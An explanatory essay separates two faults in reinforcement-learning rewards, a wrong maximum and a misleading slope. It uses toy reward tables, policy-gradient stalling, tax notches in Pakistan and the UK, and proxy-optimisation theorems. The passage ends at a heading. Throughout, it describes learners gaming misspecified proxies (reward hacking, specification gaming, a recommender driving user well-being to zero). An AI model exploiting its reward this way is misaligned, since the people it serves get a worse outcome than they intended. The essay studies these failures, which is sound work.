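# Two faults in a reward function: a wrong maximum and a misleading slope

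## What a reward's maximum and its slope each do

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent or the learner, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that actions that preceded a high reward become more likely. Researchers tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots for years, and developers now use it routinely on language models. Someone has to supply the reward, but a formula or scoring model that captures exactly what its designer wants is rarely available.

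A reward can fail its designer in two ways. One is a wrong maximum, where the behaviour that earns the most reward is bad. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, illustrates this with King Midas, who asks a genie to make everything he touches turn to gold. The genie does so, and the king loses his food, his water and his daughter. A more skilful genie would not have helped, because the wish itself was wrong.

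The other fault is a misleading slope. The top-scoring behaviour is what the designer intended, but a learner that improves in small steps doesn't reach it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, use the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. The objective, freeing the fingers, is sound. But pulling, the most direct way to pursue it, makes no progress, and pushing the fingers together, which does work, looks like a step backwards.

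### Policies, returns and gradients

A policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions. In each situation, it assigns a probability to each possible action. A language model is a policy because it maps a prompt to a probability distribution over possible outputs.

The return of a single run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. At a discount factor of 0.9, three successive rewards of 1 give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Chance affects both the learner's choices and the world's responses, so we compare policies by their average, or expected, return.

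The goal, or true reward, is what the designer wants, while the proxy reward is what the learner trains on. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives some current examples of the gap between them. A reward model fit to human preferences is a proxy for those preferences. A set of unit tests is an incomplete proxy for correct code. Rewards in mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps.

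The maximum of a reward is its highest expected return over all available policies, and a perfect optimiser is an imaginary learner that always finds a policy achieving it. Real learners don't always find one. A neural network's policy depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the gradient of the expected return is the list of rates at which the return would change if each parameter moved slightly. A gradient method computes or estimates the gradient, takes a small step in the direction that raises the return fastest, and repeats. "Slope" is a looser word for the same information about which small changes to the current policy would raise the reward, and by how much.

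Any method that works through small improvements of this sort is a local search, so it never compares its current policy with a very different one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) accordingly uses "optimise" to mean running a search process that tends towards higher reward, without guaranteeing that it will reach a global or even a local optimum.

### Five behaviours in a row

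Suppose a learner can choose among five behaviours, arranged in a line. Their values under the goal are 1 to 5, in order, so the designer wants the fifth. The learner can see the reward of its current behaviour and of the behaviours on either side. It moves to a neighbour with a higher reward if there is one, and otherwise stays put.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
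| Reward A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Reward B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Under reward A, a learner that starts at the first, second or third behaviour climbs one behaviour at a time to the fourth. It stops there because the fifth has a reward of only 2. A learner that starts at the fifth, which is the behaviour the designer wanted, also moves to the fourth, because the fourth has a reward of 5. A perfect optimiser would choose the fourth behaviour too, so improving the search would not help.

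Reward B has its highest value, 6, in the right place. A perfect optimiser chooses the fifth behaviour and the designer is happy. Now start a local learner at the second behaviour, where the reward is 2. To its left is a reward of 3 and to its right a reward of 1, so it moves left, to the worst behaviour of the five. It stays there, because the only way out leads back through lower rewards. (Some tax thresholds put earners in a similar position, where a small rise in income costs money and a large one pays.)

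The other starting points under reward B give different results. From the fourth behaviour the learner moves up to the fifth, and from the fifth it doesn't move. From the third, the result depends on the search rule, because both neighbours have higher rewards, 2 and 4. A learner that always takes the larger improvement goes right and ends at the best behaviour. A learner that chooses at random between improvements goes left half the time, and then it ends at the worst.

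The two rewards also show that a maximum and a slope constrain each other very little. The first four values of reward B could be changed to any numbers below 6, which would change the slopes between them, and the maximum would still be at the fifth behaviour. Conversely, a very high reward several places away has no effect on a learner that looks only at the behaviours next to its current one.

### Defining the two faults

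Let Π be the set of available policies. For a policy π, let R(π) be its expected return under the proxy and G(π) its value under the goal. Let G* be the highest goal value that any policy in Π achieves, and let d be the largest shortfall from G* that the designer would tolerate.

A reward has a wrong maximum if some policy that maximises R over Π has G(π) < G* − d.

Whether a reward has a wrong maximum depends on the tolerance d. Reward A leads to a behaviour worth 4 when 5 was available, so it is faulty if d is 0.5 but fine if the designer can accept losing a whole unit. The word "some" in the definition matters when policies tie for the highest reward. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns 1, as does cleaning the whole house, so a perfect optimiser has no reason to prefer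 the clean house. It seems safer to count this as a wrong maximum, though a more lenient definition could require every tied policy to be bad.

Whether a reward R has a misleading slope also depends on the learning algorithm L, the starting policy π₀ and the number of training steps T. R has a misleading slope for a given L, π₀ and T if every policy that maximises R has G(π) ≥ G* − d, but the policy that L reaches from π₀ after T steps has G(π) < G* − d.

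Whether a maximum is wrong depends on the reward, the goal and the set of policies, while whether a slope misleads also depends on where the learner begins, how it searches and how long it runs. Reward B misleads a learner that starts at the second behaviour but not one that starts at the fourth. If the learner looks two places away instead of one, it also escapes from the second behaviour, because its search now includes the fourth, which has a reward of 4. To escape from the first behaviour, it would have to look three places ahead, since it already has a reward of 3 there and the rewards within two places are 2 and 1.

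Under this definition, a bad enough algorithm makes every slope "misleading". A learner whose steps have zero length, for example, would fail on any reward. Lehman and Stanley's notion of a deceptive objective has the same weakness, and they deal with it by asking whether a *reasonable* algorithm would reach the objective in a reasonable amount of time. That test is vague, but something like it seems unavoidable. It also leaves room for dispute over whether a misleading slope means the reward is misspecified or only that the learner is weak.

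Most existing definitions do not separate the two faults. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite order. Rewards A and B are both hackable, since A ranks the fourth behaviour above the fifth and B ranks the first above the second. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses a broader definition, on which a reward is misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the goal's ordering of outputs. This also covers both rewards. Hackability was meant as a worst-case test, which is sensible if nobody can predict the path of training. But as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, knowing that a pair of rewards is hackable does not tell us whether the policy that training actually produces is good or bad.

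*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) comes closer to describing a wrong maximum. Its formal definition of reward hacking requires only that the proxy greatly overestimate the true reward of some action in some state. It adds that an agent may then converge to the policy that maximises the proxy but does poorly by the true reward. Only this second condition describes a wrong maximum. Reward B, for example, greatly overestimates the first behaviour, giving it 3 where the goal gives it 1, but its maximum is still in the right place.

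### Slopes that point the wrong way and slopes that give out

Lehman and Stanley write that the gradient of an objective may be "misleading or uninformative", which are two different faults. They work in evolutionary computation, which improves a population of candidate solutions by selection and random variation. Researchers in that field have studied "deception" since at least Goldberg's work of 1987. Goldberg originally called a problem deceptive if good small building blocks, once combined, failed to produce the best whole. Lehman and Stanley use the word more broadly. They call an objective deceptive if pursuing it is unlikely to uncover a path to it, and they attribute the fault to the objective rather than the search.

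A reward's slope can run in the opposite direction to the goal's. Between the first and third behaviours, Reward B falls from 3 to 1 while the goal value rises from 1 to 3. Each move the learner makes there raises the reward but lowers the goal value.

Other slopes never oppose the goal but still leave the learner stuck. Reward C, with the values 1, 2, 2, 2, 6, never falls as the goal value rises, and its maximum is right. But a learner that starts at the first behaviour moves to the second and stops there, at a goal value of 2, because neither neighbour has a higher reward. Reward C isn't hackable on the five behaviours taken singly, because it ties some of them but never reverses a pair. A learner can therefore fail to learn anything useful from an unhackable reward.

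(That verdict on reward C is fragile, as it happens. If policies can mix behaviours at random, an even mixture of the first and fifth has an average reward of 3.5 and an average goal value of 3. The fourth behaviour on its own has a reward of 2 and a goal value of 4, so the two scores now disagree. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general: over the set of all policies that may randomise, only trivial pairs are unhackable, such as those in which one reward is constant.)

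A learner can also stall where there is no plateau. Shang and colleagues analyse policy gradient methods, the main family of methods for training language models by reinforcement learning. In the simplest version of their setting, each output has a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Training changes the logit of an output y at the rate

π(y) × (R(y) − average reward),

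where π(y) is the output's current probability. An output gains when its reward beats the average, but it gains in proportion to how often the policy already produces it.

Suppose three outputs have rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1, and these rewards match the goal exactly. The starting policy gives the outputs probabilities of 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01, so the average reward is 0.07. The mediocre output's logit then grows at 0.10 × 0.53 = 0.053, nearly six times as fast as the best output's, which grows at 0.01 × 0.93 = 0.0093. As the mediocre output becomes more probable, the average reward climbs towards 0.6. This cuts the best output's advantage from 0.93 to about 0.4 while its probability is still small, so progress becomes very slow. Shang and colleagues prove that a stall of this kind can last arbitrarily long.

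I find this the hardest case to pin on the reward.

The reward scores every output exactly as the goal does, so it is faulty only relative to a learner that initially produces the best output one per cent of the time. The proof covers a simplified setting with a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy much simpler than a neural network. Shang and colleagues distinguish this stalling from reward hacking, in which a bad output scores above the best one, so maximising the proxy leads to the bad output. An undeserved middling score for a bad output leaves the maximum intact, but the learner may linger at that output.

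No single paper is agreed to have first paired the two faults, and their names vary. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, discussed both without naming the pair. He used "reward hacking" for clever solutions that score higher than the intended one, and contrasted it with the poor local optima that learners fall into even under a good reward. His example of a local optimum was a simulated two-legged robot, rewarded for forward speed, that learned to travel on its back. He thought local optima were a much more common problem than reward hacking. Two years later Tessler, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, replied that newer methods were better at escaping local optima, as one would expect if the fault depends partly on the learner. A forum post, *A misalignment taxonomy*, describes a similar idea called "gradient misalignment", where a bias in the gradient steers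 a system away from its objective.

### The four combinations

A reward's maximum can be right or wrong whether its slope is helpful or misleading. A slope is helpful here if the learner ends within the designer's tolerance of the best goal value, and misleading otherwise. With a tolerance of 0.5, all four combinations can occur in the row of five behaviours.

| Maximum | Slope | Rewards, 1st to 5th | Perfect optimiser chooses | Local learner |
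|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Helpful | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5th | starts at 2nd, ends at 5th |
| Right | Misleading | 3, 2, 1, 4, 6 (reward B) | 5th | starts at 2nd, ends at 1st |
| Wrong | Helpful | 6, 1, 2, 3, 4 (reward D) | 1st | starts at 3rd, ends at 5th |
| Wrong | Misleading | 1, 2, 3, 5, 2 (reward A) | 4th | starts at 2nd, ends at 4th |

Reward D has its maximum at the worst of the five behaviours, yet a learner that starts at the third climbs steadily to the best and stays there. Anyone who judged the reward by that result would think it sound. A learner that can search more widely finds the maximum of 6. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) warn in *Specification gaming* that a very good algorithm may exploit a slight misspecification that a poorer one would never discover, so the poorer one ends up closer to what the designer intended.

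Shang and colleagues show how far such protection extends. If the proxy and the goal disagree only about outputs that the starting policy almost never produces, training on either yields nearly the same policy for some time, even if one of those rare outputs has the highest proxy reward. The starting probability that their theorem allows for these outputs shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so to guarantee this for a longer run, the outputs must be far rarer at the start. In practice, the protection may last longer than the theorem guarantees.

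Correcting the maximum may also repair the slope under reward A, because the slope there leads to the wrong maximum. With other rewards, the slope can remain misleading. For example, if the rewards are 3, 2, 1, 6, 4, a perfect optimiser chooses the fourth behaviour, while a learner that starts at the second moves to the first, which is bad by the goal and well below the maximum by the proxy too. Swapping the last two values corrects the maximum and produces reward B, but the learner at the second behaviour still moves to the first.

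## Tax thresholds that punish a small step upward

A government that taxes income sets how much people keep of each extra unit they earn, much as a designer sets a learner's reward. Some tax schedules contain a dip like the one in reward B, and tax records show how large numbers of people respond to it.

Suppose a government takes 10% of all income from people who earn up to 50,000, and 20% of all income from people who earn more. Someone who earns exactly 50,000 pays 5,000 and keeps 45,000. If they earn one unit more, their tax bill doubles and their net income falls to about 40,001. Above the threshold they keep 0.80 of each extra unit, so they must earn 56,250 before their net income returns to 45,000.

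Economists call a threshold like this a notch. If the 20% rate applied only to income above 50,000, as in a more familiar kind of schedule, the threshold would be a kink. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) describes a notch as a break in the level of the choices open to a person and a kink as a break in their slope.

| Income | Net income with the notch | Net income with the kink |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 45,000 |
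| 50,001 | 40,001 | 45,001 |
| 56,250 | 45,000 | 50,000 |
| 70,000 | 56,000 | 61,000 |

With the notch, incomes just above 50,000 are "strictly dominated". Someone who earns 53,000 could work less, earn 50,000 and have more money after tax. The dominated range is as wide as the jump in tax at the threshold divided by the share of any extra income that people keep above it, here 5,000 / 0.8 = 6,250.

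### Whom the dip misleads

A person who cares only about net income and could earn as much as 70,000 does best by earning all of it, because that leaves 56,000 after tax, compared with 45,000 at the 50,000 threshold. But if this person starts at 40,000 and takes on a little more work at a time, the slope misleads them, because each step raises their net income until they reach 50,000, and the next step lowers it by 5,000. Someone who can't earn more than 54,000 does best to stop at 50,000, because 54,000 leaves only 43,200, and a better search wouldn't change that.

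The slope of net income is 0.9 just below the threshold and 0.8 just above it, and the whole loss happens at the threshold itself. A gradient method that used only those two slopes would miss the loss and keep increasing income past the threshold. A taxpayer who compares one payslip with the next does notice it. The loss also affects a learner whose behaviour varies at random, because its average return includes incomes on both sides of the threshold. If income is normally distributed around its target with a standard deviation below about 2,350, average net income dips as the target passes the threshold. With a wider spread, the average rises all the way.

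Work also costs effort. Waseem, in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, uses a model that subtracts a money value for effort from net income. With one choice of its parameters, a person who would earn n in a world without tax has the payoff

income − tax − (n/5) × (income/n)⁵.

In this version the elasticity of earnings is 0.25, so people's earnings rise by 0.25% when the share they keep of each extra unit they earn rises by 1%. Two people, Asha and Ben, face the notch. Without tax, Asha would earn 60,000 and Ben would earn 80,000.

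| | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Best income above the threshold | 56,700 | 75,700 |
| Net income there | 45,400 | 60,500 |
| Cost of effort there | 9,100 | 12,100 |
| Payoff there | 36,300 | 48,400 |
| Payoff at 50,000 | 40,200 | 43,500 |

Asha would take home 400 more by earning 56,700 than by earning 50,000, but that isn't worth the extra work to her. She stops at the threshold, as a perfect optimiser in her place would. Ben does best at 75,700, but if he raises his income gradually from 40,000, he finds at 50,000 that the next step would cost him 5,000. He stays there, with a payoff about 4,900 lower than at 75,700.

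People who would earn between about 51,300 and 70,100 without tax do best at the threshold, as Asha does. Those who would earn more are in Ben's position, and those who would earn less never want to reach the threshold. People who would earn about 70,100 are indifferent between stopping at 50,000 and earning about 66,300. If everyone optimised perfectly, nobody would earn between 50,000 and about 66,300, a much wider gap than the dominated range. At lower elasticities, the top of the gap moves down towards 56,250.

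Asha isn't making a mistake, so whether the schedule has a wrong maximum for her depends on what the government wanted. If it meant to raise revenue without discouraging work, the maximum is wrong, because the behaviour that pays her best is not the behaviour the government intended. For Ben, the maximum is right but the slope is misleading, so a single threshold can have both faults at once for different people.

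### How economists measure the response

To see whether a threshold influences the incomes people report, economists look at how many people report each income, because one person's tax return cannot show this. That number should change smoothly from one income to the next if there is no notch. A notch produces an excess of people just below the threshold, called bunching, and a gap above it.

In *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, Kleven and Waseem (2013) developed a way to measure both the pile and the gap, and applied it to Pakistan. They sort taxpayers into narrow income bins, leave out the bins around the threshold, and fit a smooth curve to the rest. The curve estimates how many people each omitted bin would have held without the notch. The excess over the curve just below the threshold is the bunching, and the shortfall above the threshold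 is the missing mass. The two amounts should match, because the people in the pile would otherwise have been above the threshold. Kleven and Waseem therefore widen the omitted range above the threshold until the amounts are equal.

The dominated range also provides an estimate of how many people don't respond to the notch. Nobody who understood the schedule and could freely adjust their income would choose one in that range, however much or little they liked work. If the curve predicts 1,000 people there and 700 report such incomes, then 70% of people aren't responding to the notch, and the bunching comes from the other 30%. Dividing the observed bunching by 0.3 gives an estimate of how much there would be if everybody responded.

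That last step assumes that the unresponsive share stays the same a little further above the threshold. The share probably rises, because people further up gain less by coming down. Kleven and Waseem therefore treat the resulting elasticity as a lower bound. Simulations in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (2024) also suggest that conventional estimation methods may underestimate elasticities and overstate the precision of the estimates.

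Some of the pile would be there even if the tax rate didn't change, because many self-employed people report incomes in whole thousands and governments tend to put thresholds at round numbers. Kleven and Waseem separately analysed the self-employed filers who didn't round, about 40% of the total. For the full group, they compared the pile at each threshold with the piles at similar round numbers where the tax rate didn't change.

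### Pakistani taxpayers at the notch

Pakistan's income tax in these years worked like the first schedule above, with a single rate on a person's whole income that rose at each threshold. The study, which Waseem describes in full, covers all personal income tax returns filed for 2006 to 2009, about four million in total. Self-employed people faced thirteen notches as their rate rose from 0 to 25%, and wage earners faced twenty as theirs rose to 20%. At 500,000 rupees, one more rupee of income cost a self-employed person 12,500 rupees in tax and a wage earner 5,000.

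People bunched below every notch that the researchers examined closely. Among self-employed filers who didn't round their reported incomes, the excess at the four upper notches was 1.7 to 5.5 times the height of the fitted curve. Among wage earners, whose notches were smaller, it was 0.3 to 0.8 times that height. Yet many people reported incomes in the dominated ranges, where earning less would have left them with more money after tax.

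| Group and threshold (rupees) | Width of dominated range | Share not responding |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, 300,000 | 8,108 | 68% |
| Self-employed, 500,000 | 14,286 | 51% |
| Self-employed, 600,000 | 17,647 | 86% |
| Wage earners, 400,000 | 4,145 | 91% |
| Wage earners, 500,000 | 5,236 | 89% |

The shares in the last column compare the number of people found in each range with the number that the fitted curve predicts, so the 91% figure is not the share of all wage earners who were in a dominated range. Between 4% and 5% of the self-employed non-rounders were in a dominated range in any one year.

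Some people may accept the loss deliberately because a higher income now could lead to better pay later. This motive should matter least just above the threshold, where the extra income is tiny and the tax loss is largest. But the unresponsive share is almost the same in the lower half of each range as in the whole range, which suggests that the prospect of better pay explains little.

Confusion partly explains why people report incomes in the dominated ranges. Waseem checks whether the tax people calculated matched the income they reported. Among self-employed non-rounders, it did not match on 13% to 30% of returns in the dominated ranges, depending on the year, compared with 5% to 9% of returns just below the thresholds. People also rarely stayed in these ranges. Of the 30,120 non-rounders who filed every year, 4.3% were in a dominated range in 2006 and 3.6% in 2009, but only 0.11% were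 in one all four years. Wage earners face a further obstacle because many have contracts that fix their hours and pay.

Local search could also put people there, though the study doesn't test for it. In the example with two rates, suppose Clara would earn 55,000 without tax and already earns more than 50,000. Her best income above the threshold is about 52,000. From there, a small change in hours in either direction makes her slightly worse off, but earning 2,000 less would raise her net income from 41,600 to 45,000. So a person who searches in small steps can get stuck on either side of a notch.

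The pile below the threshold is also ambiguous, because it may contain both people like Asha, who have found their best income, and people like Ben, who have stopped too early, and their tax returns look the same. Kleven and Waseem's method assumes that those who respond choose the best income available to them. On that assumption, the elasticities are small, mostly between 0.05 and 0.15 for the self-employed (by the lower-bound method) and generally around 0.05 or less for wage earners. The incentive at a notch is so strong that even someone with an elasticity of zero would leave the dominated range if nothing prevented it.

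### Kinks in the United States and Pakistan

A person who passes a kink keeps less of each further unit of income but never loses by earning it, so there is no dip to block a taxpayer who moves in small steps. Some people may still stop exactly at the kink because extra work was worth it at the old rate and isn't at the new one, though nobody would if income didn't respond to tax rates (an elasticity of zero).

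In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) looked for such people in US tax returns. He found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low earners that grows with earnings up to that point and then stops growing. All of it came from the self-employed. He also found bunching at the income where people first owe income tax, but none at any other kink in the schedule. A simple model of tax evasion can account for the bunching at the credit's first kink, since self-employed people have more control over the income they report. Bunching in tax returns is therefore not always evidence about how much people work.

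Pakistani companies provide a sharper test, because the government moved their kink. Companies paid either 35% of profits or 0.5% of turnover, whichever was larger, so the rule switched where profits were 0.5/35, or 1.43%, of turnover. Waseem reports bunching at that point of 4.4 times the height of the fitted curve. The bunching vanished when the government dropped the turnover tax in 2008. In 2010 the government doubled the turnover rate, which moved the kink to 2.86%, and companies bunched there instead. This is good evidence that the tax rule caused the bunching. But changes in real production alone could explain it only if output were implausibly sensitive to tax, with elasticities from 15 to 133. Misreported costs are a much more likely explanation.

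### The British childcare limit

Benefits, like taxes, can create notches. In Britain, Tax-Free Childcare gives working parents of young children up to £2,000 a year towards childcare costs, and working parents in England can also get up to 30 hours a week of funded childcare. The government's guidance on *Tax-Free Childcare* rules out a claim if either partner expects an adjusted net income above £100,000 in the tax year. Best Start in Life's *Eligibility for Tax-Free Childcare*, an official page last updated on 9 April 2026, gives the same limit. *Childcare support could be substantially improved without substantial Government cost* (2026), from the Centre for Analysis of Social Exclusion at the London School of Economics, confirms that a family loses both forms of support completely once one parent's earnings pass the threshold. A couple earning £101,000 and £20,000 therefore gets neither,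 even though a couple earning £99,000 each can get both.

Some help remains, because all three- and four-year-olds get 15 funded hours whatever their parents earn, according to St Helens Council's *Eligibility*. The size of the cliff therefore depends on the child's age and how much childcare the family uses. The Department for Education's *Working families saving thousands on childcare costs* puts the average saving from funded childcare at £8,000 a year for each child.

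A parent who loses £8,000 of support at £100,000 has to earn another £20,000 to recover it, even before National Insurance. Between £100,000 and £125,140 the government also withdraws the personal allowance, the first £12,570 of income on which people pay no tax. This raises the effective income tax rate to 60%, so the parent keeps 40p of each extra pound. Polish Express' *12 tys. rodziców odmówi podwyżki, by uniknąć pułapki podatkowej £100k* cites a think tank's estimate that a family with a two-year-old in nursery loses £16,500 of support. By £125,140 that family would have recovered only about £10,100.

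The same article reports figures from the Centre for the Analysis of Taxation (CenTax), a research group that used government tax data. About 1,100 parents held their income below the limit in 2022, and CenTax projects that nearly 12,000 will do so by 2030. Some parents turn down promotions or cut their hours, but they can also reduce their adjusted net income without working less, by paying more into a pension or giving to charity.

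### Gradual withdrawal and what it costs

The obvious way to fix the two-rate schedule is to charge 20% only on income above 50,000, which turns the notch into a kink. Asha then earns 56,700 instead of 50,000. Her payoff rises to about 41,300 and her tax rises from 5,000 to about 6,300, so both she and the government gain. But if Ben had already found his best income, he earns 75,700 under either schedule, and his tax falls by 5,000. Everyone else who was comfortably above the notch gets the same tax cut.

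A government that wants to keep that money can phase the extra 5,000 in. Suppose that by some higher income X people are again to pay 20% of everything. The rate on each unit between 50,000 and X must then be

20% + 5,000 / (X − 50,000).

| Phase-in ends at | Rate on each extra unit until then |
|---|---|
| 56,250 | 100% |
| 60,000 | 70% |
| 75,000 | 40% |
| 100,000 | 30% |

Widening the phase-in range lowers the rate but applies it to more people. If the phase-in runs to 100,000, Asha earns about 54,900, which is more than at the notch. Ben faces a rate of 30% instead of 20%, and his best income falls from 75,700 to about 73,200. The repair helps people near the threshold but somewhat weakens the incentives of people well above it. Giving a language model partial credit for half-right answers is a similar repair.

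A narrow phase-in can still leave a misleading slope. Suppose the 70% rate runs from 50,000 to 60,000, and Dev would earn 72,000 without tax. His payoff peaks at about 53,300, falls until 60,000 because extra work at 70% tax isn't worth the effort, then rises to a higher peak at about 68,100. His net income never falls as he earns more, but his payoff does, so if he raises his earnings in small steps, he stops at the lower peak.

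Kaplow (2022), in *Optimal Income Taxation*, discusses this problem in general terms. Where the tax rate on extra income falls as income rises, as it often does at the end of a phase-out, two different incomes can meet the usual condition for a person's best income. A slight change in the schedule may then make someone jump from one to the other. Kaplow calls such people "jumpers" and describes a published result on the best two-rate income tax that was wrong because its author had overlooked them. When Slemrod and colleagues redid the analysis in 1994, the best schedule in their simulations had a lower rate in the higher bracket, and nobody chose an income within a certain range.

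Britain already withdraws the personal allowance gradually, which creates the 60% rate. Polish Express' *Rząd rozważa zmiany w darmowej opiece nad dziećmi w UK* reports a proposal to withdraw childcare support in the same way, by 28p for each pound earned above £100,000. Together, the two withdrawals would take 88p of each extra pound. A parent with £8,000 of support whose pay rises from £100,000 to £110,000 currently ends up £4,000 worse off. Under the proposal, the same parent would gain £1,200. That removes the dip, but this family's support would not run out until pay reached about £128,600, and 12p in the pound is little reason to take on more work, so a parent with Asha's view of effort might well still stop at £100,000.

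Removing the limit would avoid the high rate but cost more. CenTax put the cost at £520 million for 2028, while *Kemi Badenoch vows to end Jeremy Hunt's £100k childcare cliff edge* (Alencar, 2026) gives about £700 million a year for a Conservative pledge to remove it.

Lower down the income scale, support falls from 85% of childcare costs to 20% when a family moves from Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, to Tax-Free Childcare. In CASE's model, a single scheme that reduced support smoothly would substantially raise the disposable income of 26% of working families and give substantially less support to 7%. The results depend on assumptions about how parents would respond.

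### Learning agents under a learned tax

In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) put reinforcement learning agents into a small simulated economy on a 15-by-15 grid. The agents collect materials, trade them, and earn coins by building houses. Each action takes labour, and some agents are more skilled than others. A tax planner sets rates for seven income brackets and shares the revenue equally among the agents. Each rate applies only to income within its bracket, so the schedule has kinks but no notches. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether such agents would stall below a notch.

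The planner also learned, and its reward was the agents' total coins multiplied by a measure of equality, which is 1 when all agents have the same amount and 0 when one agent has everything. It adjusted the tax rates by calculating how a change would affect the agents' next learning step, and how that would affect its own reward. Yang and colleagues compared it with a planner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which follows an earlier system, the AI Economist, and with fixed rates based on the US federal income tax.

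When all agents learned from scratch, the new planner achieved the highest reward of the three. Its taxes left incomes less equal than the US rates did, but the agents traded and built more. It taxed the lowest bracket much more heavily than the US schedule did, and the next bracket relatively lightly. Yang and colleagues suggest this gave agents less reason to stay in the lowest bracket. But each method was run only four times. In another version, where the agents had first trained without taxes, the planner's reward collapsed in one of four runs.

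In that second version, the planner also followed a misleading slope for a time. In the run that Yang and colleagues examined in detail, it taxed the skilled agents heavily early on, which made incomes nearly equal. Its reward rose to a peak at about episode 1,300 only because the agents were slow to respond and were still working as they had before the taxes. They then learned that high earnings no longer paid, and by about episode 8,900 their activity had fallen to its lowest point. The planner changed its rates, and output recovered between episodes 25,000 and 100,000 with little change in equality.

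A much simpler game in the same paper has a threshold in the incentive itself. An agent can earn 10 by leaving through a door, but only if others pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. A bonus of 0.9 for pulling the lever is no better than none, while a bonus of 1.1 is enough. The new planner learned to give just over 1 to the agents who were needed to pull the lever. The ordinary planner succeeded in one run out of eight, and that run used the same random seed that the researchers used to tune its settings. Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to a delay. A bonus changes what agents do only after they have learned from it, so the planner's reward in a given episode contains no information about the bonuses it gave in that episode.

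## Rewards whose highest-scoring behaviour is the wrong one

Reward A, in the row of five behaviours, has a wrong maximum because it scores the fourth behaviour above the fifth. A designer can create such a reward by leaving out something that matters, giving the right things the wrong weights, measuring a stand-in for the goal, or rewarding a step towards the goal as if it were the goal.

### Leaving something out when resources are scarce

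Leaving a goal out of the reward function does little harm if the learner can achieve all the goals together. Suppose the household robot that Skalse and colleagues describe earns 1 for cleaning the attic and 1 for cleaning the bedroom, while its owner cares most about the kitchen. If the robot has all day, the reward gives it no reason to clean the kitchen or to avoid it. But if it has time for only two rooms, it will never clean the kitchen, because it would have to skip a room that earns a reward.

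*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general model of this kind of scarcity. The state of the world is a list of attributes, and a person wants more of each. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as possible.

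Their first theorem is that if the robot settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest possible value there. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score more, so the robot would not have settled.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can total at most 100. This cap represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

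| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system reaches the best possible state, then moves on to one worse than where it started. After the best state, the proxy gains about 0.14 while true utility loses 1.86. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and utility eventually fell below its starting level each time.

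How far true utility can fall depends on how low the attributes the proxy omits can go. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a smaller example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. The constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, true utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. True utility is highest when x and y are both 3.32, which gives 6.64.

| Lowest possible beauty | Happiness at the proxy's maximum | True utility there |
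|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −3 | 4.31 | 1.31 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

Each further cut in beauty adds almost no happiness, but the proxy still rewards it. In their second theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under a certain condition, a robot optimizing any incomplete proxy will bring utility down to any given level or lower, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for any level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than u. One set of assumptions that guarantees this relies mainly on diminishing returns to every attribute, relative to the resources it requires.

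Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It's too weak because the floors may not be low. If beauty can't go below 0, and beauty and happiness both start at 2 for a utility of 4, then maximising happiness raises utility to 4.25. The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. Squashing x + y into a scale from 0 to 1 changes neither the best state nor the state the robot reaches, but the theorem no longer applies.

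Neth replaces the condition with two simpler ones. Under "minimal balance", every best state has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. The robot drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, so it can't end in a best state, and the proxy has a wrong maximum at a tolerance of zero. Under "actual balance", some omitted attribute starts above its minimum, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Switching the robot on then makes the outcome worse than leaving it off. In the example with a floor of 0, minimal balance holds wherever the world starts. Actual balance holds if the world starts at 3 and 3, which is worth 6, but not if it starts at 2 and 2.

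These conditions seem better, since a designer might be able to judge whether they hold. But like the original theorem, they concern only where the robot ends up. They don't give a time by which things go wrong, and a robot that stops early, as in the second row of the first table, may do a lot of good.

### Wrong weights, wrong measures and too narrow a scope

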